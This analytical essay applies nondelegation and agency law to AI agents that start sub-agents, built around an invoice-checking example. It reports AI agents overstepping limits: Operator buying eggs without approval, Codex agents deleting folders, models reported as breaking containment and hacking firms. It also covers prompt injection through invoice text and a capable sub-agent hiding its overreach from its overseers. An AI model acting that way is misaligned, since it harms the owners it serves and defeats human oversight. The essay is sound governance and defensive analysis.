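A judge who reviews a delegation by Congress knows which agency received the power and which statute granted it, and can strike the grant down. The invoice owner's agents work without any of these arrangements. The main objection to the comparison is that a doctrine made for government makes little sense without the rest of government around it. It depends on five premises:

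1. Delegates are lasting offices that the law names.
2. Authority arrives by a recognizable act, usually a statute.
3. All authority comes from one source.
4. An independent court can void what a delegate does.
5. Somebody can remove, punish or sue a delegate that oversteps.

AI systems don't fully satisfy any of them, though government doesn't always do so either.

### Offices that last

The Environmental Protection Agency keeps its name and most of its duties while its staff come and go. People know where to complain, and a judge can compare this year's rule with last year's. A sub-agent that checks ten invoices, by contrast, may exist for less than a minute. The same model may then run as a supervisor in another job, with no memory of the invoices. If the check was wrong, nobody can go back to the sub-agent for an explanation.

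Government gives power to an office, so the power remains when the officeholder changes. A developer can do something similar by defining a role with a fixed scope, such as "invoice checker", and running every sub-agent that checks invoices under it. The role outlasts each sub-agent, and the records of its work collect under one name.

But a lasting role may not come with steady judgment, because a developer can replace the model behind it overnight. Xu and colleagues' mixed teams show how much such a change can matter. A good record therefore applies only to a particular combination of models and instructions, and the owner should stop relying on it when that combination changes.

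Private law never required a delegate to hold a lasting office. The ship's master who took the hats to the West Indies, for example, was a delegate for a single voyage.

### Whether an instrument can be a delegate

Some lawyers think a sub-agent isn't a delegate. Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, takes this view in her 2026 article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, quotes her description of such software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In DeMott's view, the software is not the legal agent of the developer or the user. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and the agent needs its own assets because it can owe money for losses it causes.

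Adrian McCullagh reaches a similar conclusion from British, Australian and American law in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). He argues that because software has no legal personality, it can't give legal assent, hold property, act as a trustee or bear responsibility.

If they are right, the invoice agent delegates nothing when it starts a checker, just as one part of a machine delegates nothing to another. The maxim that a delegate cannot delegate would not apply, because the agent would not be a delegate. This seems correct as an account of current law. But the developer is a person and can still follow a rule about appointing sub-agents when designing the system, which doesn't have to consent to the rule.

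Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, use the law this way in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that satisfies it. They insist that this is only an analogy, partly because companies could use a more literal reading to escape liability. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, suggesting to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

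DeMott warns that people who borrow selectively from agency law may separate its terms from the doctrines that give them meaning. This could easily happen with sub-agents. A developer could borrow the permission to appoint them, perhaps by citing a custom among programmers, but drop the appointing agent's responsibility for them because software can't be held responsible. The resulting rule would be looser than agency law. A developer who borrows the permission should therefore also name a company that is responsible for the sub-agents.

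Other parts of agency law would suit the owner less. The law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that her agent knows. Suppose the checker noticed that a supplier's account number had changed but left the change out of its summary. If this rule applied, the owner would count as knowing about the change even though no human had seen it. DeMott suggests that the rule could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is more cautious, because it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows". A record of the text the checker received would be easier to produce, but it wouldn't show that the checker had noticed the change.

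### Telling an instruction from other text

A statute is easy to recognize because Congress passes it by a fixed procedure and the government publishes it. A coal producer can't change an agency's powers by sending it a letter demanding higher prices, however official the letter looks.

A language model receives its instructions and everything else as text. Desai and Riedl explain that a company's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, describe which tools the model has and how to use them. Software combines this prompt with the user's request and sends both to the model. While working, the model also receives invoices, web pages and messages from other agents. A line on an invoice that reads "The owner has approved this payment" can therefore reach the model by the same route as the owner's real approval. Developers can label the parts of this text and train models to give some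 parts more weight, but a model can still confuse them.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by recording grants of authority outside the conversation. The program that controls payments can check a signed record of the owner's permission instead of relying on the text of the invoice. Claude Code applies the same idea by not letting agents relay a user's approval. If one agent tells another "She said yes", the second has reason to check, because the first may have misreported her answer without meaning to, as in the chain where "for approval" became "once approved".

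A signed record protects powers that a program can list, such as sending money. It gives less protection to the work itself, which can depend on documents the owner didn't sign. For example, the checker is supposed to take into account a letter announcing that a supplier has changed banks, but the owner's signature on her instruction can't show whether that letter is forged.

Private agents have always faced some of this uncertainty. A merchant's agent might have taken orders from a clerk who only claimed to speak for the merchant. But an attacker who finds wording that fools one AI agent can try the same wording on every copy of it.

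### Three principals at once

In 1789 James Madison described the executive branch as a "chain of dependence", in which officers of every grade depend on the President, and the President on the community. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that description in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An AI agent may instead answer to three parties at once: the company that developed the model, the business that built a product on it, and the user.

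OpenAI ranked such parties in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. As Desai and Riedl describe it, a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds on the platform, then the user's, and finally the document's other guidelines. So AI agents do have some hierarchy, but the invoice owner ranks below two companies whose instructions she may never see.

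In one of the document's examples, a store called Acme has told its assistant to steer customers toward Acme's products, and a user asks to buy a competitor's. OpenAI approves of an answer that declines and offers to describe Acme's similar products. Desai and Riedl point out that if this assistant were an agent in the legal sense, it would be the store's agent, not the customer's.

Few customers would object to that in a store, but the owner could reasonably object if her invoice agent worked the same way. Suppose the business that sells her the product earns a commission from the verification firm, and its system prompt tells the agent to consult that firm whenever bank details look doubtful. The agent would obey a party that outranks her. But her suppliers gave their bank details to her, and the business has no right to decide who else receives them.

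A ranking shows whose order wins, but the owner also needs to know who held the power in the first place. Locke's principle that nobody can transfer more power than he has gives a better answer here. The model company and the business may restrict their own services, for example by banning fraud or the use of sub-agents. They may not widen what the owner allows anyone to do with her records. If P, B and U are the sets of actions that the model company, the business and the user permit, the agent may do only what appears in all three:

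permitted actions = P ∩ B ∩ U

The business's order to consult the verification firm fails this test because the owner never permitted the disclosure. If the owner allows sub-agents but the business forbids them, the agent may not start one.

The formula doesn't help when an agent chooses badly among permitted actions. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent's company has a deal with one seller, so the agent pays that seller $350, although another vendor sells the identical model for $300. All three parties permitted a purchase at that price, and the user may never find out that she overpaid.

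Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl propose adding loyalty to the user and disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone. When the invoice agent sub-delegates, loyalty would require it to choose the helper that best serves the owner. The agent's company should also tell her about any payment it gets for that choice, since she could hardly discover this from the result.

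Government officials can have divided loyalties too. The majority in *Slaughter* rejected the idea that independent agencies answer only to the public. It thought freeing officials from the President's oversight often just makes them more subservient to Congress.

### Checks without a court

No judge oversees what an AI agent delegates to a sub-agent. Desai and Riedl argue that software can provide much of the missing control, and that in some ways it controls agents more firmly than the law controls people. The law can order human agents to keep their principals informed, but they have far more room to disobey than a program that reports every purchase. The law also relies on the fear of liability, whereas an online service can require proof of identity and payment before it does anything.

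In one hypothetical example, a historian, Marla, asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. It tries to buy the book, but the credit card company declines the charge because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. For smaller purchases, she could set an alert for anything over $250 and ask the card company to stop the transaction, or dispute the charge later.

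Sellers can also refuse to deal with an agent whose purchases lead to too many returns or disputes, though they may need a court to enforce the refusal. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, which had used its browser to shop on Amazon's site while concealing that an AI agent was involved.

A bank, like a court, is independent of the company that made the agent, and it acts much faster. But it checks whether the agent's owner can cover a payment, not whether she agreed to it. If she has $30,000 in her account, a $20,000 payment to a forger could go through. She also can't undo a disclosure of her bank details by disputing a charge.

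These controls also work only when the agent has to go through another company. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, can execute any command the user could type. The Codex agents that deleted personal folders didn't need anything from a bank or a seller.

For harms outside commerce, Desai and Riedl rely heavily on safety training and the login requirements of online services, which they describe as strong barriers to rogue agents. That reliance now looks excessive. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026.

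Their argument that software makes monitoring easier is stronger. A court usually sees the record that an agency prepared and has to guess what officials said to one another. A complete log would show every message between the owner's agent and its checker. Xu and colleagues could identify which handoff had lost a user's limit because they had the messages. Desai and Riedl expect companies to keep logs in case of litigation. But the owner may want to sue the company that keeps the log, so someone else should hold a copy.

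A log shows what an agent did but may not show why, since the agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Desai and Riedl suggest having agents explain their plans before taking any step they can't reverse. Suppose a user says only that an urgent document must reach another city by 9 a.m., and couriers charge $75, $100 or $150. If the agent says it plans to pay $150 because the job is urgent, the user can correct it before it pays.

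An agent's explanation of its plan is useful even if it misdescribes the model's inner workings, because the user is judging the plan. But the agent has to wait for an answer and then carry out the plan it described. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but a *Washington Post* reporter said it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. It would be safer for a separate program to hold the purchase until the user replies.

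### Removal, punishment and liability

The owner can stop a sub-agent more easily than a President can dismiss an official, but stopping it may achieve less. A new official brings different judgment, while restarting the same model with the same instructions gives the owner a delegate with the same weaknesses. Punishing the software is no better, because penalties don't deter it. Developers can retrain a model and change how every copy behaves, but they need a reason to spend the money, which liability could provide.

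Lawyers still disagree about who should pay when an agent causes harm. Stan finds no clear answer in the law on hacking by autonomous agents. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies accountable for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

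DeMott thinks apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when a user presents a software tool to outsiders as acting on the user's behalf. Mik doubts this is necessary, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway. Apparent authority also requires the outsider to perceive two entities, a principal and an agent. Customers may see a company's bot as part of its website, as the tribunal did in the Air Canada case. The doctrine is even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other.

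Mik's objection is convincing for a single agent with a single user. In a chain of agents, people may disagree about whose tool the last agent is. If the verification firm's agent contacts the owner's bank, it could be the firm's tool or the owner's. It would then help to ask who led the bank to think the agent acted for the owner, which is close to DeMott's approach.

Liability can also be harder to establish when an agent is hijacked. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an invoice, and the checker follows them and sends the criminal the suppliers' bank details. According to McCullagh, a developer or a business that deploys an AI system is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security or a failure of control. The criminal's act can make it harder to determine who caused the loss. Victims can sometimes ask a court to infer negligence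 from the accident itself, but this is difficult if nobody had exclusive control of the system, and several companies may share control of a chain of agents.

McCullagh notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and security weaknesses as possible defects. He still finds that existing doctrines leave some victims without a remedy, and he supports considering compulsory insurance or strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

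Until legislators adopt something like that, a design rule on sub-delegation could help courts decide what counts as a failure of control. A developer that lets every sub-agent inherit the payment tool would be harder to defend if other developers had accepted a rule against it. Desai and Riedl raise the possibility of "safe harbor" statutes that use rigorous tests to show whether a company followed best practices. Such statutes could reward careful developers, but a weak test would also protect careless ones. For instance, testing a single agent would reveal little about how it directs other agents.

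### The government's own structure changes

American officials with delegated powers haven't always been easy to remove either. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and gave its five members seven-year terms. The President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, the same day it struck down the industry codes in *Schechter*. So the Court enforced the nondelegation doctrine at its strictest while accepting limits on the President's control of officials.

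President Trump dismissed two commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of the permitted causes. In *Slaughter*, six justices held that the protection violated the separation of powers, and the Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It did not decide whether Congress may protect other officials, including those at the Federal Reserve.

In a separate ruling the same day, the Court held that the administration had failed to let the Federal Reserve official Lisa Cook argue her case when Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A court order had kept her in office while she sued, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

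For about ninety years, courts applied the nondelegation doctrine while Congress could protect some agency heads from dismissal, so the doctrine can't depend on a fixed structure of control. But changes in government are publicly recorded in statutes and judgments, whereas the owner of an AI agent may not learn that its software has changed.

Suppose she approves the use of sub-agents in June, and in July an update lets the business choose them through its system prompt. Her approval is on record, but she gave it when her own agent chose them. Justice Gorsuch raised a similar concern about Congress in his *Slaughter* opinion. A developer that changes who controls the sub-agents should ask for her approval again.

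### When the principal cannot judge the delegate

The replies so far assume that someone on the owner's side can recognize a bad result. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Legislators can delegate to a central bank because they can monitor it, assess its performance and take the power back. In Rost's example, a future superintelligence with authority over a limited area might understand its principals far better than they understand it, which would undermine their ability to monitor it.

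Rost's framework has six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. Four of them show structural failures in this case. Better institutions might solve the problems with scope and resilience, but Rost thinks the problems with legitimacy and domination need new theory. People can't accept a ruler's reasons if they can't follow them, and even a kind ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions.

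Superior ability wouldn't settle the question of authority. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than others doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Judge Williams took a similar view of the state regulators when he gave no weight to their expertise.

Rost also finds that separate checks start to fail together when the difference in ability is extreme, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. This could happen in a chain of agents. An orchestrating agent that approves results, an owner who can stop the work and a court that awards damages can act only if someone notices that a sub-agent overstepped. A sub-agent able to hide this from one of them might hide it from all three. Justice Kagan's argument that two separate limits don't affect each other would then be much weaker.

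The owner can open the invoices herself, and an invoice checker is not a superintelligence. She may be unable to spot a good forgery, but people often rely on experts whose work they can't fully check. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can accept an authority because of its track record, without understanding its reasoning, but only if they can judge its performance independently. The owner can partly judge the checker's performance, since a supplier whose money went to a forger will eventually complain.

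As delegates become harder to judge, the owner will get more protection from limits that don't require her to understand their work. Rost similarly argues that people should be able to override a powerful system without needing abilities they lack. The owner can rely on a $20,000 ceiling or a list of permitted recipients even if she can't detect a forgery, as long as no agent can alter the program that enforces these limits. The intelligible-principle test offers less protection here because someone still has to judge whether the delegate followed the principle, and a sufficiently capable delegate might mislead that person.
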